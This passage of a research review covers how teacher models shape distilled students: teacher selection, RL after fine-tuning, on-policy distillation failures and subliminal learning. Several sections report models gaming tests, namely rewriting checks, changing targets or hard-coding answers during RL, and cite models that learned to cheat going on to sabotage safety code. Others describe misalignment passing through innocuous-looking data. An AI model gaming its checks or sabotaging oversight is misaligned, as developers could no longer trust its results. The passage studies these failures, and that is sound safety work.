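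Across the eleven teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. Qwen3-14B reached 78.6 percent when trained on solutions chosen by the ratio from 33 candidates per problem, compared with 70.2 percent with random choices and 77.4 percent with the best single teacher. A sample of 200 solutions per teacher was enough to choose a good teacher.

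The exact formula deserves less confidence than the idea behind it. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 cuts the correlation from 0.86 to 0.70, which suggests the choice of 100 may be partly fitted to these datasets. The researchers have no theory that predicts the ratio, and they trained only on mathematics.

Both quantities depend on the wording of a solution, which could be natural to a student that can't follow the argument. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures the ability to follow the argument more directly, by giving the student the opening part of a teacher's correct solution and counting how often it can finish it. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses less compute. It has each candidate teacher explain a problem in its own words and the student score only the first 100 tokens.

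### When a strong teacher does harm

A badly matched teacher can leave a student worse off than no teacher. In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), Motif Technologies' report on an earlier model, the student solved 51.8 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark. Adding traces from seed-oss-36b raised this to 63.7 percent, while adding traces from gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9 percent. Motif hypothesizes that gpt-oss-120b breaks its reasoning into steps of a different size and structure from the student's. The size of the drop is uncertain because there is only one score per teacher, but gpt-oss-120b also did poorly across the 55 pairs, which makes it easy to believe that its traces hurt the student.

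Even when teacher and student belong to the same model family, training on the teacher's outputs can help the student on one task and harm it on another. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained small agents on the trajectories of Gemma 4 31B. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, the smallest Gemma student's success rate rose from 24.5 to 50.4 percent. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the same student's rate fell from 43.1 to 19.1 percent, although the teacher's was 53.1 percent. The students had learned to search like the teacher but not when to stop, so they kept looking at products until they ran out of turns.

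Students also copy how much a teacher writes. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, which asked about material supplied in the context. Kimi K3 scored highest of the teachers (27.0), but its student scored lowest (19.7). The best student (22.8) was trained by a teacher with a middling score. Each student's reasoning was typically about as long as its teacher's. A strong model may need only a few lines to reach an answer, but a weaker model that copies this brevity leaves out steps it needs.

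On some tasks, the better teacher still produces the better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise articles, using two teachers of equal size, only one of which was a reasoning model. The reasoning teacher's summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student's scored 75.1. The other teacher's summaries scored 68.8, and its student's scored 56.9, which was no better than before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends first checking that distillation helps at all, then choosing the higher-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially. This advice is for tasks that the student cannot already handle from pretraining. That is probably why it differs from the mathematics results, where most of the teachers were good enough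 and the students had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

### Whether RL erases the difference

Most developers follow SFT with RL, which might erase the effects of the choice of teacher. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team found that it did. They fine-tuned three copies of a small experimental Qwen model, each on traces from a different teacher (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview). After the same long course of RL on mathematics, all three reached similar accuracy on competition problems, including the copy trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b, which had done so badly as a teacher in other experiments. The researchers conclude that developers should worry less about seed data and more about RL itself.

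Their claim applies to long, stable RL runs, which are hard to achieve. In their other experiments, training collapsed when they left out a correction for small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar result for the quality of seed data. One model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 medical prompts. The researchers trained one set of students on the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt and another set on the four lowest-scoring. Students trained on the better answers had a small early advantage, but it had largely disappeared after 300 steps of RL.

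Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *ASTER* with a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python. They used gpt-oss-20b to generate 45,000 successful trajectories and sorted them by how many times the teacher called the tool. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different subsets and applied the same RL to each resulting model. The 4,000 trajectories with at least nine calls gave the best final accuracy, ahead of the full set, the 37,000 with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. Students that began by calling the tool rarely tended to continue doing so, reasoning at length and running code only to check the answer.

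A score taken right after SFT would have been misleading. In the full recipe, the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72.7 to 54.6 percent after SFT on the nine-call trajectories, then rose to 85.0 percent after RL. Similarly, Reflection AI's rewritten chat demonstrations made no difference until RL began. Each student made six passes through its data, so the best subset, which was also the smallest, involved far fewer weight updates, and some of its advantage may come from doing less damage to the student.

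Zeng and colleagues also ran RL on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, using the customer-service tasks. The model first trained on expert trajectories earned higher rewards during RL than the original model did, but afterwards the two scored about the same on held-out tasks. A third version, first trained on the student's own attempts with the expert's written explanation of each mistake and a corrected action, scored around five points higher than either.

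| Study | Task | What differed in the seed data | RL | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics in text | Which of three models wrote it | Long, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt | Little or none |
| *OPD Before RL* | Medical answers | High-scoring or low-scoring answers | 300 steps | Little |
| *ASTER* | Mathematics with Python | Number of tool calls, with one teacher | Up to 18,000 tokens of context | Many calls best, few worst |
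| Zeng and colleagues | Customer service with tools | None, expert trajectories, or critiques | 300 steps | About 5 points for critiques |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments varied different things. Zheng and colleagues changed the teacher but kept the kind of behaviour much the same, since all three teachers solve problems by reasoning at length in text. The *ASTER* experiment used one teacher and varied the behaviour. RL can only reinforce what the model tries, and in *ASTER* the model made eight attempts at each problem. If it makes long use of the tool in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of this happening at least once in eight attempts is 0.8 percent. If it does so in one attempt in five, the chance is 83 percent. Seed data that make a useful behaviour common can therefore have a lasting effect, whichever model wrote them.

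The failure on held-out tasks probably has a different cause. Zeng and colleagues used the same tasks for SFT and RL, and they suspect that the student memorised details of the expert's solutions and that RL then strengthened this memorisation. *ASTER*, by contrast, drew its seed problems and RL problems from different collections.

Training length could explain part of the disagreement. Three hundred steps on a 4-billion-parameter model may be too few to remove the effect of the starting point, and none of these experiments varied both the behaviour in the seed data and the length of RL. The Qwen result is good evidence that the teacher's identity doesn't have to limit a student's final accuracy in mathematics, but it provides little evidence about agents or about anything the student picked up that the reward doesn't measure, such as behavioural traits.

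More seed data does not always help, either. With Qwen3-4B on the MATH benchmark, *SPEAR* (2026) got its best result after RL when it used 30 percent of the problems for SFT on a teacher's answers. The paper attributes the worse results at larger shares to less varied attempts by the student, but larger shares also left fewer problems for RL.

### Teachers that get the problem wrong

On-policy distillation separates a teacher's influence from its answers, because the teacher only scores text that the student has written. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, gave each of two small students a choice of two teachers. One was a larger model made by the same recipe as the student. The other had been through additional RL on mathematics. The researchers trained the students separately on 7,000 problems that both teachers had answered correctly and 7,000 that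 both had answered wrongly. The table shows the change in average accuracy on six sets of competition problems, in percentage points:

| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers got wrong | Problems both teachers got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (additional RL) | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (same recipe) | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (additional RL) | +13.7 | +13.4 |
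| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B (same recipe) | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The teachers with additional RL helped the student even on problems those teachers had failed, while the other teachers barely helped even on problems they had solved. The teacher JustRL-1.5B is the student model after RL, so the two are the same size.

A teacher that gets a problem wrong can still recognise a sensible next step. "Wrong" here also means wrong in a single attempt, so the teacher might have solved some of these problems on another try. Yang, Tang and colleagues think that the student partly learns how uncertain to be at each token. A good reasoner keeps several continuations open at some tokens and commits to one at others. To test this, they used the R1-Distill student as its own teacher, which had taught it nothing, and rescaled the teacher's probabilities at each token to make it exactly as uncertain as JustRL-1.5B,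 without changing the order of its preferred tokens. After 100 steps, this hybrid had raised the student's accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for JustRL-1.5B.

They also found, across ten teacher–student pairs, that the student gained most from teachers whose pattern of hesitation differed most from its own. This fits the case against very familiar text, since a student has nothing to correct when its teacher already agrees with it. All ten pairs involved mathematics, students of at most 1.7 billion parameters and teachers of at most 8 billion, so the result may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

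### One teacher under different instructions

The same model can also produce different training data depending on how a developer runs it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, used the Chinese model GLM-5.1 as the teacher throughout. In each condition it made five attempts at each of the same 300 software issues, and a 124-billion-parameter student trained on all 1,500 trajectories, failures included. The scores are percentages of issues solved, averaged over three training runs:

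| How the teacher worked | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| With a reviewer's advice, kept in the training data | 64.6 | 41.6 |
| With the same advice, deleted afterwards | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Guided by earlier attempts it could not see | 65.7 | 42.8 |

The researchers removed the reviewer's messages and any reasoning that explicitly credited them, but left every action in place, including those the advice had prompted. If a reviewer had told the teacher in the `mean` example that the fault lay in `stats.py`, removing that message would leave a trajectory in which the teacher opens the right file at once for no visible reason. A student trained on it would learn to make a lucky guess.

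Whether deleting the advice helps the student is less clear. The student trained without it scored 1.6 points lower on one benchmark and 0.6 points higher on the other than the student trained with it, a difference of four or five issues in each case. In a separate test, the teacher read a summary of earlier attempts, and the summary stayed in the training data. The student trained on that data scored 1.3 and 2.8 points lower than the one trained on independent attempts.

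The SWE-Trail method in the last row keeps such information away from the teacher. Software searches five earlier attempts at an issue for points where they went wrong, such as reading more files after an edit instead of running the tests. When a new attempt reaches a similar point, the teacher proposes several next actions without access to the earlier attempts. The software briefly runs two of these actions from the same point and continues with whichever makes better progress.

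This produced 345 successful trajectories, compared with 292 from independent attempts, but the additional successes alone do not explain the student's gain. The same procedure without the earlier attempts produced 329 successes and raised the Multilingual score by only 0.1 points. The benefit of including the earlier attempts is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of −0.2 to 4.6 points on that benchmark. A second student, Qwen3-14B, also did better with the guided trajectories than with independent attempts, by 3.1 and 2.4 points.

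Labelling all of these datasets "GLM-5.1" would be accurate but would hide how they differ. Provenance records therefore need to include the teacher's instructions and the information it could see, as well as its name. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on research agents, GPT-5 wrote the seed trajectories under a system prompt that specified the search procedure and asked for simulated reasoning, so a student's search habits come partly from whoever wrote that prompt. The teacher in *OPD Before RL* could read the marking scheme while it answered, which no student can do in use. Someone who receives only the finished trajectories may be unable to reconstruct these conditions, so the developer has to record them when the teacher runs.

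## Experiments on inherited mistakes and shortcuts

Developers usually filter a teacher's trajectories by result, so a shortcut that passes the tests stays in the training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a few such shortcuts can do. They turned Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, into a small programming task. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the check so that it always passes. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could tell exactly which responses were hacks.

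The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions without encouragement to cheat, and 15,599 of them passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of the passing solutions were hacks. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the check. The researchers left the hacks in, as a developer who trusted the tests would, and fine-tuned open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the whole set. They then ran RL with the test result as the reward.

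After SFT the students hardly ever hacked, so an evaluation at that point would have shown little sign of the problem. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to hack in 80 to 90 percent of attempts, and they solved fewer puzzles honestly. Neither model learned to hack when the researchers skipped SFT and went straight to RL.

As with tool use in *ASTER*, RL can reinforce a habit that appears in only a few of the eight attempts at each problem. An attempt that uses a hack always earns the reward, and on a hard problem it may be the only one that does, so training makes hacking more likely.

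Removing the hacks before SFT prevented all of this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout the same RL run, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy in the study. The rest of the SFT data was the same, so the hacks were responsible.

Student models varied widely in how easily they learned to hack. Llama-3.1-8B never did, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked in fewer than 20 percent of attempts. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, 5 percent of them hacks, it hacked in about 80 percent of attempts. A contamination level that is harmless for one student or dataset therefore may not be safe for another.

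The students may also have copied the teacher's way of cheating. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from RL alone, changed the target instead. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

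The habit spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, 3 percent cheated before any training and 38 percent cheated after RL, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. A judge model decided which solutions cheated, and it agreed moderately well with human annotators. The paper also cites work at Anthropic in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to help malicious users and sabotage safety-related code.

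Cleaning the SFT data this thoroughly requires a way to check whether the real task was solved, which developers often don't have. It is easier to penalise edits to the test files during RL, since developers can detect these by comparing files. This penalty kept hacking below 20 percent, and the student still improved at the puzzles. Telling the student in the prompt not to modify the tests also reduced hacking, but its honest success rate fell to about 40 percent with one wording and to zero with a stricter one.

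### Honest solutions from a teacher told to cheat

Removing the hacks worked when the teacher had not been asked to cheat, but a 2025 experiment showed that it can fail when the teacher's instructions encourage cheating. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. To pass it, the model had to write a special case for those three numbers. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so 28 percent of the time.

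The researchers generated ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a judge model and by hand, which left 146. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the instruction to cheat removed from the prompt. The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training on the same honest solutions with the instruction kept in the prompt made it hack less often.

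One explanation is that the filter left suspicious reasoning in the training data. Half of the reasoning traces referred to the tests, 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent included a remark that one was wrong. In the minimum problem, the reasoning included the option of adding a condition to satisfy the bad test, but the final function was correct. The student model was already likely to produce correct code for an easy problem but unlikely to produce reasoning about working around the tests, so much of the training signal may have come from that reasoning.

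The other explanation is hidden signals, as in subliminal learning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more often after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model trained without the instruction hacked more than a copy trained with it. Hidden signals should be weak or absent when the student has a different base model from the teacher, so this result favours visible reasoning as the explanation. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, as would be expected if hidden signals also contributed.

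A more direct test would be to train on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted. If hacking still rose, leftover reasoning could not be the cause. The researchers did not run this test, and they studied only one kind of coding task. They also found the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs. That version needed no judge, so a faulty filter is an unlikely explanation.

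The influence, whether visible or hidden, depended on which instructions the student saw in training. During RL, Khalifa and colleagues included a sentence in the prompt telling students about the loophole, and the students used it almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence after training, hacking almost disappeared, because training had tied the behaviour to the sentence. If a developer instead deletes the instruction from the training rows, the student learns the behaviour it caused as its default. Deleting the reviewer's advice in the *SWE-Trail* experiment similarly left actions without a visible reason. Inspecting the finished solutions would not reveal the problem, so a developer needs the original prompt to know that the data carry this risk.

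### Copying a known error

On-policy distillation leaves no teacher-written text to filter. Whether the teacher's errors reach the student depends partly on the direction of the KL divergence. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teachers that made a known error at a known rate. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. Before distillation, the students almost never made this error.

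The table shows how much each student's error rate rose, in percentage points. For comparison, the SFT column shows the result of training on lists the teacher wrote:

| Student | Teacher's error rate (percent) | SFT | On-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
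| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Students trained with SFT made the error about as often as the teacher. Forward KL passed on most of it, and reverse KL passed on essentially none. The same pattern appeared when the teacher made the error in only 2.25 percent of its lists. After 84 training steps, students trained with forward KL made it in 99 of 6,400 lists, about two thirds of the teacher's rate, and those trained with reverse KL made it in none.

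Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, error included, so the difference is in how fast the student gets there. Let $p$ be the student's probability of closing the list early and $q$ the teacher's, and write the student's log-odds as $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating each loss with respect to $z$ gives the push that training applies to $z$ at this decision, before multiplying by the learning rate:

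$$\text{forward KL: } q - p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Suppose the teacher closes early 20 percent of the time and the student 0.07 percent. The forward push is about 0.2 and the reverse push about 0.004, nearly fifty times weaker. The reverse push is so weak because the second formula includes the factor $p$, so a choice the student rarely makes receives very little training, however often the teacher makes it.

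To test this explanation, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward-KL gradient, without changing its direction, only at the point where the list could end early. The error then appeared in every run for both pairs of models they tested. The formula predicts which loss will pass on the error but not how quickly, partly because the model uses the same weights for all its decisions. Piskorz and colleagues found the same difference with a harmless trait. A teacher told to reason in Spanish passed the language on under forward KL but not under reverse KL.

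The protection from reverse KL is fragile. On Qwen3, tripling the reverse-KL gradient at that one decision was enough to make the student learn the error. A student that already makes the error, even rarely, also quickly learns to make it more often. Qwen3 students that started with the error in at least 0.11 percent of their lists reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09 and 0.33 percent.

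A student can also pick up a teacher's error while distillation corrects a related one. One student often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Distillation with reverse KL from a teacher with an injected error corrected the overrun, but the student began to stop early in 9 percent of its lists. A teacher without the injected error corrected the overrun just as well and caused almost no early stops.

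Longer training also weakens the protection. After 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs had acquired the error at about the teacher's rate, while the other five remained at or near zero. One run without the error is therefore weak evidence that another run will avoid it.

A student can also end up with a different fault from its teacher's. In one experiment, the task called for only a database query, but the teacher added a fixed sentence after 14.4 percent of its queries. A student trained with forward KL kept writing after 25.2 percent of its queries but never produced the teacher's sentence, most often starting a second query instead. It had learned not to stop after the query, but had rarely had the chance to learn what the teacher wrote next.

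Ordinary testing can miss inherited errors like these. Many evaluations take the model's most probable token at every step, so an error with a 20 percent probability will rarely appear. The Qwen3 students' lists looked nearly perfect under this kind of test, but in sampled outputs the same students dropped the last item about as often as their teacher did.

### Teachers that follow the student's mistakes

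Scoring can go wrong even when the teacher has no particular flaw. On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can continue sensibly from whatever the student has written. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this assumption on mathematics problems, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The researchers cut off the student's solutions at several points and had the teacher finish each partial solution 16 times.

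A separate analysis covered 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. The teacher got 82 percent of its attempts right when it started from scratch. When it continued from near the end of the student's wrong solution, it got 29 percent right, and 35 percent of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. On the student's correct solutions, the teacher's success rate never fell below 93 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Similarly, in the `mean` example, a teacher that reads a half-finished edit to the tests may predict the rest of the edit.

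The teacher could still recognise many of the mistakes it was following. When it was asked to list the errors in a partial solution, 73 to 81 percent of those it listed were real, as judged by another model using the correct answer. This share didn't fall as the teacher's own continuations got worse. It doesn't account for errors that the teacher failed to list.

The proposed repair, CriticOPD, uses this ability. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher writes a critique with the help of the correct answer. The student keeps its solution up to the last error and writes a new ending using the critique. The teacher also sees the critique when it scores the new ending, but the student is then trained without seeing it. From about three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher could reach the right answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent from the same point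 in the original solutions.

The critique also makes the scores more useful. The researchers compared short continuations that corrected an error with ones that continued it. Ordinary scoring favoured the correction by 0.24 in log-probability per token, and scoring with the critique favoured it by 1.47. This is compatible with Yang, Tang and colleagues' result that some teachers help on problems they fail, because a teacher's preferences among tokens can be informative on average and still barely distinguish a correction from a continued mistake.

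CriticOPD raised the larger student's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 54.7 percent, from 50.1 percent with ordinary on-policy distillation, and the smaller student's from 34.8 to 38.9 percent. Other methods achieved much of this gain, with the larger student reaching 52.6 percent when long solutions were cut off and 53.7 percent when the teacher took over parts of the writing. But the critique was essential to CriticOPD. When only the correct answer guided the rewriting, the student did worse than with ordinary on-policy distillation, much as the students in Mendes and colleagues' study did when they wrote solutions to fit a known answer.

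A teacher's score for a whole solution can be misleading too. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and incorrect answers that a student had written to the same question. Depending on the task and the models, the teacher's scores favoured an incorrect answer on 22 to 66 percent of questions. A larger teacher helped little in mathematics. On one set of difficult knowledge questions, the rate rose from 60 percent with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to 66 percent with a 32-billion one. The score sums disagreements over all tokens, which favours short answers, so length may explain some of these cases.

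### Teachers that reward repetition

The most visible failure of teacher scoring is a student that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced this failure by distilling Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After training, 99.4 percent of the student's answers to competition problems hit the length limit, and 38 percent were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit 2.1 percent of the time and were never severely repetitive, so the student can't have copied the repetition from the teacher's writing.

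The looping came from the scores, which covered only the tokens the student wrote, as in Motif's merge. If the student gives a word in a line of reasoning a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the score is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. In a loop, both models can predict the next word almost perfectly. If the student gives it 0.98 and the teacher 0.99, the score is ln(0.99/0.98) = +0.01. Training therefore makes the reasoning less likely but leaves the loop about as likely as before, or even strengthens it.

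*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly. After a student had repeated a phrase sixteen times, its KL divergence from the teacher was 63 times smaller than before. When given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it 93 percent of the time. The share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8 percent before distillation to 48.4 percent after it, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in a single answer. As loops became more common, a developer watching the training loss would have seen the two models agree more and more closely.

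Before training, a developer can check whether the teacher gives high scores to repetitive, wrong answers. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average score per token. When the teacher had been made by training the student with RL, the highest-scoring answers tended to be correct and short, and distillation raised accuracy by 16 points without severe repetition. The top answers under Qwen3-4B as the teacher were long, repetitive and almost always wrong.

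The simplest fix was to leave answers that reached the length limit out of the loss. This raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2 to 13.2 percent, although it excluded about 90 percent of the student's answers. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only half a percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the student before distillation did better, reaching 16.4 percent, and the loops never developed. Some of that lead reflects a stronger starting point, but the result still gives developers a reason to keep an SFT phase even when they plan to rely on the teacher's scores.

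Yu and colleagues changed the loss. Their method, TIDE, ignores tokens on which the student and teacher largely agree, which removes most of the reward for looping. If the student generates a token that the teacher rates very unlikely, TIDE lowers its probability by a limited amount, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate training. If the student gives too little probability to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, TIDE raises their probabilities directly, even if the student hasn't generated them.

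When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks stayed at 6.9 percent. TIDE raised it to 20.3 percent and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The best rival method reached 18.3 percent. When the teacher and student were closely matched, TIDE beat ordinary on-policy distillation by only one point.

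Directly raising the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens is a form of forward KL, so it also removes the obstacle that kept Li and colleagues' students from learning rare errors. In their experiments, students learned the injected error even when the loss was 95 percent reverse KL and 5 percent forward KL. TIDE considers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, but an error the teacher makes a fifth of the time would normally be among them. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, length and formatting in mathematics, which would not reveal whether their students had learned such errors.

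## Experiments on traits the data never mention

Developers can look for hacked solutions, remarks about a faulty test and scores that favour a truncated list. In *subliminal learning*, however, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data in which neither people nor models can find any sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

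### The owl experiment

The researchers used the same model as both teacher and student. They made the teacher by telling the model in its prompt that it loves owls. They then had it continue short lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

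According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control is needed because fine-tuning a chat model on numbers alone might change its answers about animals, whatever the teacher liked. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

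The researchers repeated the experiment with misaligned teachers, meaning models inclined to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

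Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait by reading many examples themselves, using models to classify them, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

Changing the student model gave the best evidence that the trait was not simply hidden in the meaning of the data. A GPT-4.1 nano student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's preference, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. If the lists had contained some general code for "owl", the Qwen student should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Both results fit the theorem about shared starting weights.

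### When the effect appears

The effect is less dependable than the owl result suggests. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tried the prompt-based version on four small open models, and only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acquired its teacher's favourite animal to a meaningful degree. They then gave the teacher its preference with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it writes, and all four students acquired the preference. A trait that barely passes from a teacher with one sentence in its prompt can therefore pass from a teacher that has the trait more strongly. Many experiments on steered or fine-tuned teachers therefore overstate what an ordinary teacher would do.

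Training settings matter just as much. Most researchers fine-tune students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change the model in. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. The student named cats as its favourite 3 percent of the time when they trained all the weights, and 87 percent of the time when they used LoRA with a rank of 1. For each setting they report the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so these figures show how large the effect can get rather than its typical size.

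Penalties on large weight changes also made the effect stronger, although limiting how much a student can change might be expected to prevent it. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with little freedom can't memorise thousands of lists, so it learns one simple change that makes all of them slightly more likely, and liking cats is such a change.

With 500,000 lists, however, the restriction was unnecessary. Students acquired the preference strongly at every rank, and so did the student with all its weights trained. If a developer runs a small pilot and finds no sign of a trait, that does not rule out the trait appearing after training on fifty times as much data.

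### How the amount of data matters

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that more data makes the inherited trait more specific as well as stronger. With 1,000 number lists, a student whose teacher loved tigers might come to prefer lions. Only 2 of 16 animal preferences were transmitted more strongly than every alternative, compared with 14 when students were trained on 40,000 lists. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students came to like related animals, cities or colours more, along with the teacher's favourite. That study covered five models, each teaching a student with the same base model.

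Dong and colleagues saw the same trend with a more dangerous trait. They instructed a teacher model to be evil and trained students on its outputs on unrelated subjects. Human judges found 11.7 percent of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 25.3 percent after 20,000 and 38.0 percent after 40,000, compared with 3.3 percent for a control.

New examples helped more than repeated ones. When Dong and colleagues held the total number of training rows at 60,000 and varied only how many were different, the preference grew with the number of different examples. Sampling noise probably explains this. A sampled token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so each example carries very little information about a slight tilt in them, and repeating the example adds none. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data (2026)* supports this explanation. A student given the teacher's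 full probabilities could recover the direction of the teacher's trait from a few hundred examples, while one given only sampled text could not.

Real training sets mix data from many sources, which ought to weaken the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization (2026)* tested this by replacing part of a 10,000-row set with numbers from an unbiased source. The student's preference grew with the share of biased rows. The paper also searched for prompts that would explain the data, and these began to name the animal at about the same share of biased rows at which the student began to prefer it. This is the most encouraging detection result so far, though a favourite animal is much easier to put into a prompt than a habit such as cutting corners when nobody is checking.

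### What in the data carries the trait

A leading explanation involves *divergence tokens*, the places in a text where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. Usually the preceding text largely determines the next token, and the owl prompt doesn't change it. Occasionally two continuations are almost equally likely, and the prompt determines which one the teacher writes. The few such choices in one list have no meaningful effect, but their effect accumulates over thousands of lists.

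In some models, the frequency of individual numbers carries much of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then made artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the number before it. Small Pythia models (160 million parameters) trained on the artificial lists still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference that the real lists gave them. For larger OLMo models the share was 5 to 36 percent, and in earlier researchers' related tests on chat models, most of the effect disappeared. Number frequencies are therefore probably a minor carrier in the models that developers use.

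### Different base models

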